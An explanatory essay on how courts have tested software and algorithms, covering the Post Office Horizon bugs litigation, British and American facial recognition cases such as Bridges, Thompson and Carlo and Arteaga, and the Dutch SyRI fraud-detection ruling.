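Subpostmasters run local post offices under contract with the Post Office, which the British government owns. In 2000 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu came to run, across all its branches. Horizon recorded each sale and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and a branch couldn't open for its next trading period until the subpostmaster had completed the accounts using Horizon's figures.

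Alan Bates and more than 500 others sued the Post Office in 2016. It maintained that Horizon was "robust" and extremely unlikely to have caused the claimants' shortfalls, which it blamed on carelessness or crime. The judge split the case and dealt with the contracts first. For the trial of the software, he ordered the lead barristers to agree a list of technical questions, and they settled on fifteen, known as the Horizon Issues. They included how far bugs could cause apparent shortfalls in branch accounts and whether Fujitsu could alter those accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

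None of the fifteen agreed questions was about why a particular branch was short in a particular month. That kept the trial manageable, but winning it didn't prove any individual claim. The fixed wording also helped the judge. When the Post Office's expert counted only bugs whose effects nobody had later corrected, Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, could reply that the agreed question was about the "potential" to cause a shortfall.

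### The error log that supposedly didn't matter

Fujitsu's support staff kept a Known Error Log, which described faults and how to deal with them. In 2017 the Post Office told the court that the log was irrelevant and outside its control. Its contract with Fujitsu showed that it did control the log. The description of the log's contents that it gave the court, which came from Fujitsu, was also wrong. However, the Post Office's barrister proposed a "pragmatic solution" in which the claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, could inspect the log at Fujitsu's premises.

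While reading it, Coyne noticed references to PEAKs, separate tickets on which engineers tracked individual problems. The Post Office handed over more than 218,000 of them two weeks before the experts' reports were due. It had said that old versions of log entries no longer existed, but about 5,000 more entries arrived in autumn 2019, months after the trial had ended, so even this unusually thorough judgment rests on an incomplete record. Fraser wrote that he probably wouldn't have reopened the trial for the late entries, because the parties needed a decision.

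The tickets were valuable because engineers had written them for each other. In some, the engineers accepted that the user wasn't at fault but still closed the ticket as user error. In 2006 one engineer wrote that a problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fraser considered these records a very good way to get at the truth. He added that if the claimants had accepted Fujitsu's description of the log, neither the experts nor the court would have learned how many bugs there were.

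### Two experts and a table of bugs

Coyne and the Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, met several times and signed four joint statements between September 2018 and March 2019, setting out where they agreed and disagreed. The most useful part was a table of 29 suspected bugs, with the years, the evidence and each expert's opinion. It let the parties argue over 29 fairly specific claims instead of one very broad one.

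Before the lawsuit, the Post Office had acknowledged two bugs. By the end of the trial it accepted 21 of the 29 entries, though it disputed how much harm most of them caused. The judge counted about 30 bugs, because some entries covered several separate faults. One bug, named after the Dalmellington branch where it came to light in 2015, had affected 88 branches over five years.

Fraser preferred Coyne's evidence, partly because Coyne and his team had examined about 7,500 log entries and tickets, nearly ten times as many as Worden. He also criticized Worden for taking sides on disputed facts. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, said he could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. Fujitsu's witnesses denied it, and Worden reported that Roll couldn't have done this. Shortly before the trial, the Fujitsu witnesses conceded that Roll was right, but Worden still didn't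 properly correct his report.

### The argument from 50,000 bugs

Worden had also tried to show by arithmetic that bugs couldn't explain the shortfalls. An average of 13,560 branches had produced about 3.1 million monthly accounts over 19 years. He adjusted this to about 8 million because the claimants' branches handled only 0.37 times as many transactions as the average. If a bug had occurred 16 times, costing about £1,000 each time, the chance of its affecting a given claimant's branch in a given month was 16 in 8 million, or 2 in a million. For the chance to reach one in ten, Horizon would need 50,000 such bugs, far more than anyone had found.

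The judge called this "a wholly flawed methodology". The multiplication is correct, but it gives the chance that a bug affects a random branch. The subpostmasters already had shortfalls and wanted to know the cause. Suppose that, in every million monthly accounts, 2 are £1,000 short because of a bug and 6 because of theft or a mistake. Bugs then explain a quarter of those shortfalls, even though they affect very few accounts. Worden's starting figure also included only the occurrences that somebody had found.

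Fraser couldn't calculate a better rate himself because the records were incomplete. Fujitsu had no central count of how many reported problems turned out to be bugs. The Post Office issued more than 100,000 corrections a year to branch accounts but had no full record of how many it withdrew after a challenge. He therefore found only a "material risk" that Horizon had caused a given shortfall in the years up to 2017. That finding was enough to reject the claim that Horizon was extremely unlikely to have caused it, but a court couldn't use it to decide whether Horizon met a numerical limit.

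### Why the judge gave three answers

The Post Office wanted one answer for the whole period, namely that Horizon "is and was very robust". Fraser (2019), in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, refused and made a separate finding on each of its three main versions:

| Version | In use | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy Horizon | 2000–2010 | "Not remotely robust" |
| Horizon Online (HNG-X) | 2010 to February 2017 | Slightly better, but its robustness was "questionable" |
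| Horizon Online (HNG-A) | From February 2017 | Far more robust, though not free of bugs |

A single answer covering every period would have been wrong. Judging Horizon only by the 2019 system, which both experts considered relatively robust, would have excused the years when the Post Office was prosecuting people on Horizon's figures. A judgment based only on the early years would have condemned software that was no longer in use. The judge said expressly that his findings were not about Horizon as it stood in December 2019. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), an internal Post Office paper on whether to appeal, lists this as the one positive finding.

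The experts also agreed that Horizon had improved partly because the Post Office found bugs in live use and fixed them. The later version's good record was therefore no evidence that earlier versions had worked.

Even three versions are a coarse division. Horizon went through 19,842 software releases, about 19 a week by Coyne's estimate, and the experts agreed that any change could introduce a new bug. According to Coyne, a release in April 2003 introduced one that made an amount appear twice in the accounts when a subpostmaster reversed a transaction. A court can't hold a trial for every release. But with conventional software, an engineer can often show that a change did not alter the relevant part of the program, in which case an old finding may reasonably stand.

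### The presumption that the computer was working

Subpostmasters who had faced criminal charges were in a much weaker position than the claimants of 2019. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, English prosecutors could use a computer record only if they showed that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this impractical. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the change took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still rolling out Horizon.

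Courts then fell back on an older common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. In principle, the defendant only has to point to some sign of a fault, after which the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable. The prosecution must always prove guilt. But Fujitsu held the error logs, and a subpostmaster could see a branch's transactions for only 42 days, later 60. Coyne and Worden agreed that some causes of shortfalls were difficult or impossible to identify from that information.

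In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, after judges had refused to stop the case over missing Horizon data. She was pregnant when she went to prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021). It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating Horizon's figure as a real loss and leaving defendants to show there was none. In 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute.

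From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. Going back to the 1984 rule would be awkward because so much evidence now passes through a computer, so the ministry distinguished evidence that software generates from material it only records, such as text messages and photographs. In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists had suggested that anyone relying on a system should first have to disclose its known errors and change records. That would have helped Misra more than a general right to question the software, which she already had. The request for views did not itself change the law, and ending the presumption would take legislation or a ruling from a higher court.

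### What it cost to find out

The Horizon Issues trial took 21 hearing days between March and July 2019. It would have ended in April, but the Post Office asked the judge to step down partway through, and the experts couldn't testify until June. The judgment and its appendix run to nearly 1,500 numbered paragraphs. The claim had begun three years and eight months before the judgment, and the first complaints dated from 2000. Some of that delay was avoidable. In July 2016, the Post Office's board approved a strategy that described its IT as not fit for purpose, and that same month the Post Office's solicitors told the claimants that human error or dishonesty was the most likely cause of shortfalls.

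The Horizon parties settled for £57.75 million a few days before the judge formally issued his ruling. Legal costs and the claimants' commercial funder took roughly £46 million of it. The Idaho case cost far less. Winmill ordered the state to pay $400,234 for four years of the plaintiffs' legal work, not counting the motions that decided the case. The state had tried to postpone paying for the time spent investigating the budget tool, but he refused because understanding the tool had been crucial. Neither case would have been worth the expense for one person with a £2,000 shortfall or one reduced budget. The claimants needed to sue as a group, with either a funder willing to wait or a law that made the losing state pay.

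### What would work on a learned model

Both courts dealt with software that people could read. Programmers had written Horizon's rules, so engineers could often trace a wrong balance to a faulty step. Idaho's formula was a very small model learned from data, but it fitted in a spreadsheet with a dollar amount beside each answer. A modern face-matching system has millions of learned numbers with no such individual meaning, and even developers can't fully explain how the largest models reach their outputs.

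Much of what the judges did doesn't depend on reading the software. Lawyers can agree on the technical questions to ask about a learned model, and experts can write joint statements about it. A court can order a developer to hand over incident reports and release notes, question the staff who wrote them, and confine its findings to one version. The Idaho inquiry into the data would work almost unchanged for a learned model, because a judge doesn't need to understand the model to ask how many records its developer collected, how many it dropped and who was missing. A judge can also ask, without understanding the model, how often staff overrule its output when they check it.

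The table of bugs is harder to reproduce for a learned model. A bug is a departure from what the programmer intended, and an engineer can correct it and check the correction. When a learned model mistakes one face for another, there may be no broken part to find. A table could still record which faces the model confuses and how often, but perhaps not why, and nobody could be sure that retraining had fixed the problem without causing another. Retraining can change a model's behavior almost anywhere, so the developer couldn't assume that the relevant behavior was unchanged and would have to repeat the tests.

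Courts would therefore depend more on measured error rates, which neither Fujitsu nor Idaho had kept. They would also need someone to explain whether a rate answers the question before them, since Worden's calculation looked precise but didn't answer the court's question. They may not get that help. In Thompson and Carlo's challenge to police facial recognition, the High Court refused to admit expert evidence.

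## Facial recognition in British and American courts

The High Court excluded the expert evidence because the claimants had asked only whether a police policy was clear enough to be law. Six years earlier, another claimant had asked English judges a wider set of questions about live facial recognition and received a fuller ruling. American courts usually consider the technology only after it has led police to arrest someone.

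### Half a million faces in South Wales

South Wales Police tried live facial recognition on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at public events. The software, AFR Locate, picked faces out of a camera feed and compared them with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. Some of those people had warrants against them, while others were vulnerable or "of possible interest". The software automatically deleted images of faces that didn't match anyone on the list. If it found a match, an officer compared the two pictures and decided whether to approach the person. The force may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all of people who weren't on a watchlist.

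Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, was near the cameras twice, once in a shopping street just before Christmas 2017 and once at a defense exhibition the following March. He wasn't on a watchlist. He lost his judicial review in 2019, but in the Court of Appeal's *Bridges v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) three judges unanimously accepted three of his five grounds:

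| Ground | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The interference with privacy had no adequate legal basis | Won | No clear guidance on where the cameras could go or who could be on a watchlist |
| The interference was disproportionate | Lost | The benefits were potentially great and the impact on Bridges was minor |
| The data protection impact assessment was inadequate | Won | The force wrote it on the footing that the cameras did not infringe privacy rights |
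| The lower court should have ruled on a policy document required by a 2018 Act | Lost | Both deployments took place before the Act was in force |
| The force breached its equality duty | Won | It had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased |

The proportionality and equality duty grounds came closest to testing how well the software worked. For proportionality, the judges weighed the actual and expected benefits of the cameras against their effect on Bridges, whose image the software had deleted almost immediately. The police were almost certain to win that comparison, which the judges could make without knowing the false positive rate. A claimant whom the system had wrongly flagged would have had a stronger case.

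### The data Dr Jain couldn't see

The Equality Act 2010 requires British public bodies to consider how their policies might discriminate. Bridges argued that AFR Locate might flag women and people from ethnic minorities more often than others, and that the police had never considered this. The lower court had excused the police because nobody was suggesting in April 2017, when they began trialling the software, that it might have this problem.

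Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, explained that face-matching programs can be biased if their training data includes few people from some groups. NEC makes the algorithm in AFR Locate, and its witness, Roberts, responded that the training data held "roughly equal quantities of male and female faces", according to the full judgment, *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*. He also said that NEC had taken great care to include a wide range of ethnicities from around the world. Jain acknowledged that he couldn't say whether AFR Locate discriminated, because he had no access to the data. NEC would not release it, for reasons of commercial confidentiality.

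The judges held that the police had a duty to investigate and could not meet it by accepting a supplier's word. South Wales Police had made no reasonable enquiries of its own, so it had broken the law, as the prison service had in Ewert's case. The court did not decide which witness was right, and it noted that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased.

NEC's secrecy about its training data was less of an obstacle than it appears, because a police force can test the finished product by sending volunteers past a camera and counting the errors for each group. A passer-by is affected by how often the product makes mistakes about people like him, which can't be reliably inferred from whether the training data was balanced.

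Ordinary deployments can't provide the same figures. Comparing the false positive rates for black and white passers-by requires knowing how many of each walked past, and the software deletes almost all of those faces within moments. The deletion protects privacy, but it also removes the denominator needed to calculate the rates. If half the wrong alerts in a log concerned black men, that could be alarming or unremarkable, depending on what share of the passers-by were black men.

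The court granted a declaration on the points Bridges had won, and the police did not appeal. The judges did not order a particular test, set an acceptable error rate or say how often a force should check again. English courts treat the equality duty as continuing, so a single check at the start may not satisfy it permanently. But a force has to decide for itself when a software update or a new location requires another check.

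### What the laboratory found at 0.6

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, evaluated police facial recognition in 2023. Police forces rely on this evaluation to satisfy their equality duties, according to a commentary by Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, academics who study the use of AI in policing.

At a similarity threshold of 0.6, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in performance between the races and genders it tested, but racial bias appeared at lower thresholds. Whether the software treats groups equally therefore depends on the threshold. If an officer lowers it below 0.6 to find more wanted people, the favorable result no longer applies, even though the software is the same.

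A finding of "no statistically significant difference" also does not rule out a real difference. Suppose the actual false positive rate is 1 in 10,000 for white people and 3 in 10,000 for black people, and a test uses 2,000 faces from each group. The expected number of wrong alerts is 0.2 for the first group and 0.6 for the second, so the most likely result for each is zero, and the test would then reveal no difference. Among 50,000 people from each group, though, the camera would wrongly flag about 5 white people and 15 black people. A lower threshold produces more errors, which makes a gap easier to detect and may also widen it. Oswald and colleagues accept the laboratory's result but point out that a difference can be unfair in practice without being statistically significant.

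Another setting that affects the result is the length of the watchlist. The software compares each passer-by with everybody on it, so each extra name is another chance of a mistake. If *q* is the chance of a wrong match in a single comparison and *N* is the number of people on the list, and if the comparisons are roughly independent,

chance of a wrong alert = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N* ≈ *Nq*

If *q* were 1 in 60 million, an invented figure, a camera using a list of 600 people, about the size South Wales used, would wrongly flag 1 passer-by in 100,000. Oswald and colleagues report that London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) prepares lists of 10,000 to 17,000 people. With 17,000, the same software at the same threshold would wrongly flag about 1 in 3,500, or 28 times as many. To keep the old error rate with a longer list, a force has to raise the threshold and miss more of the people it is looking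 for.

The formula also assumes that nobody in the crowd has a close relative on the list. Shaun Thompson did.

### Thompson and Carlo: a case about a document

On February 23, 2024, police cameras near London Bridge matched Thompson, a black man who volunteers with a group supporting children affected by youth violence, to an image of his brother. William Page, a law lecturer writing for the legal blog Inforrm, writes that the brother was on bail, suspected of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers stopped Thompson, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he wouldn't give fingerprints. According to Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that supported his case, he showed them several identity documents, but they still held him for more than 20 minutes. The Met later paid him a settlement.

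Thompson brought a judicial review with Silkie Carlo, the group's director, who said she avoided protests where the police were using the cameras. In the High Court case, *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), they challenged the policy that the Met adopted in September 2024 after reviewing its earlier rules. They didn't ask the court to rule on the stop at London Bridge.

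Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a measure that interferes with privacy, expression or assembly must have a basis in law that is clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The claimants argued that the Met's policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to put the cameras and whom to look for. They did not argue that live facial recognition was unlawful in principle or disproportionate, and they brought no claim under the equality duty on which Bridges had won. They also did not dispute the laboratory's methods or its conclusions under test conditions.

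The judges therefore read the policy to see whether it limited officers' choices. It allows the police to use the cameras in only three situations, which it calls use cases:

- **Use Case A:** places that are hotspots for crime or missing persons.
- **Use Case B:** protective security operations, such as those for major events or critical infrastructure.
- **Use Case C:** places where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted or missing person is likely to be.

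For each one, the policy sets rules about who may go on the watchlist, where the cameras may go and who must approve the operation. The parties argued mainly about crime hotspots. According to Page, the Met lays a grid of hexagons over London and scores each hexagon using three years of crime data. Those in the top 25% for their local command area count as hotspots. Officers also draw on "operational experience", which the claimants thought far too vague. The court read the phrase as meaning the force's accumulated, evidence-based knowledge, "a far cry from the 'hunch'" of one officer.

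On April 21, 2026 the High Court dismissed the claim. South Wales Police had lost in 2020 because it had no clear rules on whom it could look for and where, and the Met now had such rules. The court's reading of the policy seems right, but places would keep qualifying as hotspots however far crime fell across London. The 25% threshold is a ranking, so it identifies where crime is relatively high, and a quarter of the hexagons in each area will always qualify.

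### Why the judges excluded the experts

The claimants wanted to rely on reports by Professor Utley about how much of London the policy covered and how effective the cameras were. The court refused permission, holding that the reports didn't help with the legal issue and so weren't reasonably required in a judicial review. The court had good reason to exclude the evidence on effectiveness, because the only question in the claimants' case was whether the rules were clear, and that doesn't depend on how many suspects the cameras find.

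The evidence on coverage was more relevant. Big Brother Watch says it showed that the police could use the cameras across the vast majority of the city, and a rule that permits almost everything restrains the police very little. The court answered that the breadth of a power doesn't settle whether it is arbitrary. Officers could have wide discretion as long as sufficiently clear rules governed how they used it. A reader persuaded by Utley's maps would probably say that the objection to coverage is about proportionality, which the claimants had not argued.

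The judges accepted that Carlo had seen many deployments first-hand, but thought that she was acting as an advocate and that much of her statement was opinion. They excluded large parts of it or gave them no weight, and warned that irrelevant evidence wastes the court's time. But almost the only people who spend whole days watching these operations are police officers and campaigners, so a court will have trouble finding observers with no stake in the result unless an official body sends them.

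The judges stressed that they were not deciding the merits of facial recognition as a policing tool.

### What the judgment left open

Oswald and colleagues went through the judgment for points that the court had noticed but could not decide because the claimants hadn't properly raised them. They found five:

- **Discrimination and effectiveness.** The judges said that counsel had "no more than faintly asserted" a risk of racial discrimination. In evidence to the court, Britain's equality regulator put the average rate of positive identifications at 0.06% of the watchlist's size, with a maximum of 0.16%. For a list of 10,000 people, the average comes to six.
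- **Testing.** Nobody examined whether the laboratory's results hold on a real street, with its own lighting, image quality and mix of people.
- **Repeated watchlists.** Two deployments in different places had lists of exactly the same size. The court agreed that this was hard to explain as coincidence and that the Met might have used one list twice.
- **People with no link to the place.** A large list may include many people who are unlikely ever to pass that camera. The judges said that whether this is effective policing was not a question for the court.
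- **Daily practice.** The case concerned what the policy said, and the court did not investigate whether officers follow it.

The academics also object that the Met deletes its watchlists after each operation, so nobody can later check how officers compiled them or whom the cameras missed. They ask who will verify that the threshold is still suitable in operation, and they want an independent regulator with powers to intervene.

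The Met hasn't had to answer the questions on that list in court. On the day of the judgment, its Commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, called the result an important victory for public safety, and Police Professional's *MPS wins judicial review over use of LFR* (2026) reported that the court had found the policy lawful and its safeguards clear, precise and effective. But the ruling doesn't show whether the cameras at a particular station ran at 0.6 on a given day.

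Page points out that the Met has already installed permanent cameras in Croydon, in south London, although the policy mainly deals with mobile deployments. The court declined to consider how far the policy could cover permanent systems, because that would have been speculation. Judges have good reasons to wait for a concrete dispute, but a police force can install many cameras in the meantime. Big Brother Watch says police scanned 4.2 million faces in London in 2025 and that the government plans a five-fold increase in the technology.

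Thompson has said that he intends to appeal, and Big Brother Watch is raising money for it. No decision on permission to appeal appears to have come out by early December 2026. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on November 4, the government separately promised new legislation and an independent watchdog for police use of such tools. The Police Reform Bill would contain the new rules for England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras supports the plan but wants Parliament to define the safeguards. Whether the watchdog could answer the questions on the academics' list depends largely on whether it can inspect live deployments and order new tests, or only review documents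 as the High Court did.

### New Jersey: what the defense may see

American police often use facial recognition differently. They compare a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs, such as mugshots, and get back a ranked list of people who look similar. A criminal court then has to decide what the accused may learn about that search.

In November 2019 a man pistol-whipped an employee of a shop in West New York, New Jersey, and left with $8,950. Detectives sent a still from the security video to a state intelligence center, which found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent all the footage to the New York City police. An officer there made a new still, ran a search and offered Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two witnesses then each picked his photograph from a set of six. Whether the search produced a suspect had thus depended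 on which still and which system were used.

Arteaga's lawyer asked for thirteen items, including the software's version number and source code, its error rates and whether these came from tests or real use, every edit to the still, the scale of the similarity scores, and the analyst's training. The prosecution handed over two, the matched photograph and a ranked list of ten candidates. The trial judge refused the rest, reasoning that the search had only supplied one more photograph and that the case rested on the witnesses.

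In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision. The judges explained that a set of photographs built around a mistaken match leaves the witness "with no actual perpetrator to choose", so the reliability of the search affects that of the witness. The other candidates on the list might also be suspects. The prosecution argued that Arteaga should get the material from the New York police himself, but the court put the burden on the state because the technology was novel and untested. The court considered the two identifications flawed but did not exclude them from trial.

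This ruling made error rates and settings relevant evidence, which was more than the High Court in London would do. But the decision on what Arteaga's lawyer could see did not come until three and a half years after the robbery. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that a judge had ordered Arteaga held in jail until trial, and that the friend who could have vouched for him had died of COVID-19.

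In *State v. Tybear Miles* (June 2026), the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the rule. Miles faced a murder charge after police ran facial recognition searches with a photograph from an Instagram profile. One search ranked him eighth out of ten, and in another the top five results were all pictures of him. No witness had identified him as the shooter. The trial judge had ordered disclosure of the same thirteen items as in Arteaga's case, and the justices rejected that "mechanical application". They said that in most cases the prosecution must at least disclose which software the police used and how they used it, including the version, the operator, the original and edited pictures and the main measures of performance, such as published error rates. To get source code or other trade secrets, a defendant must first show a specific need for them.

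That order of disclosure seems sensible, because a court can't assess whether a system performs as approved until somebody establishes which system was used. Miles's own lawyer told the justices that he didn't know how helpful the source code would be, and more basic facts were missing. The New Jersey State Police had no record of a search in the case, and the public defender's office said it was "very unclear" where the results had come from.

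Published error rates may also come from using the software differently than police do. Michael King, a biometrics expert who submitted a brief, explained that police may set a very low threshold for investigations so that the list of candidates is always full. He said the scores aren't statistical confidence in the usual sense and depend on each system's algorithm. If the culprit's face isn't in the database, a search at a very low threshold can return ten wrong candidates. A false positive rate measured at a strict threshold doesn't measure how often that happens.

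### Kentucky: an arrest on a match alone

Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail in 2024 because a detective in Florence, Kentucky, concluded from a face match that he had tried to cash a fraudulent check. Prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing. On November 6, 2026, federal judge Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that somebody has committed a crime, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

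Kilmer had claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The judge wouldn't grant it at this stage. He saw "good reason" to think no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. The newsletter Uniting Now (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* that the software had also matched the suspect to a different man's Facebook profile. If that is correct, the detective had evidence that the search couldn't tell the two men apart. None of this is a finding yet, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true.

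Even weak corroboration of a face match can protect police from liability. Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023, after a face match followed by a photo line-up. She was eight months pregnant and was held for ten hours. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the judge found her arrest troubling but dismissed her claim against the officer who had prepared the warrant. The line-up probably explains much of the difference between her case and Osorio's, but it is weaker support than it appears. The software searches a large database for the person who looks most like the culprit, and a witness who remembers the culprit may well choose the same person because of the same resemblance. Better software could make this worse when the culprit isn't in the database, because it would find a closer lookalike.

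Judges can also require officers to give a full account when they apply for a warrant. In Ohio, an appeals court sent back a ruling on a search warrant in a facial recognition case, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. It told the trial judge to decide whether the police had knowingly or recklessly made false statements, and whether the rest of the application would have justified the search. Both tasks are familiar to judges and don't require them to know how the software works.

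A corroboration rule has the advantage of applying whether the software is right 60% or 99% of the time, so it doesn't have to change when the software is updated, and a court can enforce it by reading the officer's file. A police department that follows such a rule will make fewer wrongful arrests even if it never measures the software's error rate. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's policy already treated a match as only a lead, and a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of matches in arrest warrants.

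For the same reason, enforcing the rule can't show whether the system meets the standard it had to meet for approval. Suppose a department runs 1,000 searches in a year and three of them end in lawsuits over wrongful arrests. The other 997 might all have found the right person, or 400 might have produced a stranger whom a detective then ruled out. The court would see the same three lawsuits either way. It also wouldn't see the searches that missed a culprit who was in the database, because nobody sues over those. And if the department replaced the software in March, a ruling about a February arrest would establish what officers must do with the next match, but not whether the new version makes more mistakes than the old one.

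## The Dutch SyRI ruling and models withheld from the court

In 2020, three judges in The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting fraud, without seeing its model, the factors it used or the tests that supposedly showed it worked. They ruled against the government, largely because nobody outside it could check the system. The EU's highest court has since dealt with similar secrecy around credit scores, including what happens when a company says that an explanation would reveal a trade secret.

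### How SyRI produced a risk report

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) combined government records to find people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes or breaking labor law. Public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax office, proposed each project together, and the Minister of Social Affairs approved it. A project could use 17 categories of data, including records of work, fines, taxes, housing, education, debts and benefits. The Hague District Court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that wouldn't qualify (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

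A foundation that handles data for municipalities replaced names and addresses with codes and ran the records through a risk model. The model awarded points for each indicator it found, with more points for rarer ones. If someone's total reached a cut-off, the foundation decoded that person's records and sent them to analysts at the labor inspectorate. The analysts chose which cases to investigate, and the minister issued a risk report on each. Reports could stay in a register for two years. People could ask whether they were in it, but the government didn't have to notify them.

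Giving more points to rare indicators makes sense only if those indicators are more common among people who cheat. One example in the parliamentary papers was a person who has several lock-up garages in one neighborhood and registers several vehicles in a short time. That is unusual, but the person could be a fraudster or a hobby mechanic. Only the results of past investigations could show which is more likely.

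### What the judges couldn't check

In March 2018, a group of civil-liberties organizations led by NJCM, the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, sued the government. They believed that SyRI searched data for patterns and might be a self-learning system. The government replied that SyRI compared existing records using a simple decision tree. It wouldn't disclose the model or the indicators, because people could then change their behavior to avoid detection. The judges said they therefore could not assess the government's description of SyRI. They assumed in the government's favor that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the legislation allowed it.

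The court decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and requires a fair balance between a measure's purpose and its intrusion. The judges accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion. The claimants argued that SyRI projects had produced no results, but the court held that the government didn't have to show in advance that SyRI would work. Dutch media had reported that SyRI had not uncovered a single case of fraud (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021, *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*).

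The court ruled against the government because SyRI's safeguards were inadequate. A risk report could seriously affect someone who didn't know it existed. SyRI could process a great deal of data, and the government had used it only in "problem" districts, so the system might treat low income or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. The government said the inspectorate had validated the model, but neither the legislation nor the evidence showed how. The judges therefore couldn't tell whether anyone had dealt with the risk of bias. The analysts' check for errors didn't reassure them, because its method was secret too.

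The judges also objected that no independent body reviewed a whole project before it began. Each participant checked only whether its own data was needed, and the committee that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud. The court concluded that the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to justify the intrusion. It did not find that the model was inaccurate or that it discriminated.

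| What the court had to decide on | Result |
|---|---|
| Section 65 of the SUWI Act, the legal basis for SyRI | No binding effect for the claimants and the people they represent |
| Chapter 5a of the SUWI Decree, the detailed rules | Same |
| Section 64 of the Act, which lets public bodies share data against fraud | Survived |
| Order to disclose the risk models of two projects | Refused, because a separate administrative procedure was available |
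| Order to destroy all the data | Refused as too general |

The claimants had won without seeing the model, and they still couldn't see it afterwards.

### A finding about the model or a rule about proof?

The court's reasoning that SyRI fails because judges cannot check it is mostly a rule about who bears the burden of proof. It is almost no evidence of whether SyRI worked. Under Article 8 the state must justify its intrusion, so missing evidence counts against it, and a government that withholds its model risks judges assuming too little in its favor. That seems fair when the government holds all the evidence.

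But the court applied this rule unevenly. It required the government to show that it had controlled the risk of bias, but not that SyRI caught anyone. I think the judges should have required that too, since a system that finds no fraud can't justify much intrusion, however open it is. The figures should have been easy to produce, because the participating bodies had to report the outcome of each risk report to the minister within 20 months of a project's start.

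The ruling also concerned more than what the government could prove at trial. If the government had privately shown the judges an excellent validation study, that might have settled their doubts about the model in use. But the legislation let officials adjust the model after each round of feedback and develop new ones, without requiring independent review, and the judges could still have objected to that.

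### Would better paperwork have been enough?

Appelman and colleagues support the outcome but are concerned about the court's reasoning. They argue that the court treated secrecy as a problem that safeguards can fix, and discrimination as a matter of procedure. They see transparency largely as a precondition for addressing the harder question of whether the state should put people under suspicion in this way at all. The court did leave room for a procedural fix, because it said that further legal safeguards could compensate for the lack of insight into the model.

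The government soon proposed a new law on data sharing, which critics called "Super SyRI". It targeted financial fraud, money laundering and organized crime, but ministers could extend it to social welfare by decree. Appelman and colleagues thought it left too much to later decrees, which would avoid a full parliamentary debate on each system.

The force of the paperwork objection depends on what the documents must contain. A form with a box for "validated" changes very little, but a report on how many flagged people had committed fraud, broken down by background, would force someone to count those cases. Review also goes beyond paperwork if an independent reviewer can refuse a project. The ruling sets no minimum standard of performance, so a poor model with complete documents might survive for a while, though a claimant could use those documents to challenge it.

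### Would disclosure help people cheat?

The government's reason for secrecy is good for some indicators but weaker for others. If people learn that a third garage adds points, a fraudster can rent it in a cousin's name. But another example in the parliamentary papers was a welfare recipient with savings in an account that the tax office knew about and the local welfare office didn't. The easiest way to avoid being flagged for that is to declare the account, which is what the government wants people to do.

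The government could also have published the model's results without its indicators. Suppose a project covers 10,000 households and the model leads to risk reports on 200 of them. Investigators confirm fraud in 20 of those, and in 4 of 200 households picked at random. Fraud is then five times as common among the households the model flagged (10% against 2%), although 90% of them had apparently done nothing wrong. These numbers wouldn't help a fraudster much, but a judge could use them to weigh the benefits against the intrusion.

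SyRI's rules would have produced only one side of this comparison. Participants had to report what became of the people in risk reports, but nobody had to check a random sample. The foundation also had to destroy its remaining project files within four weeks of passing on the flagged cases. Like the deletion of faces in South Wales, this protects privacy but makes it harder to find out whom the system missed.

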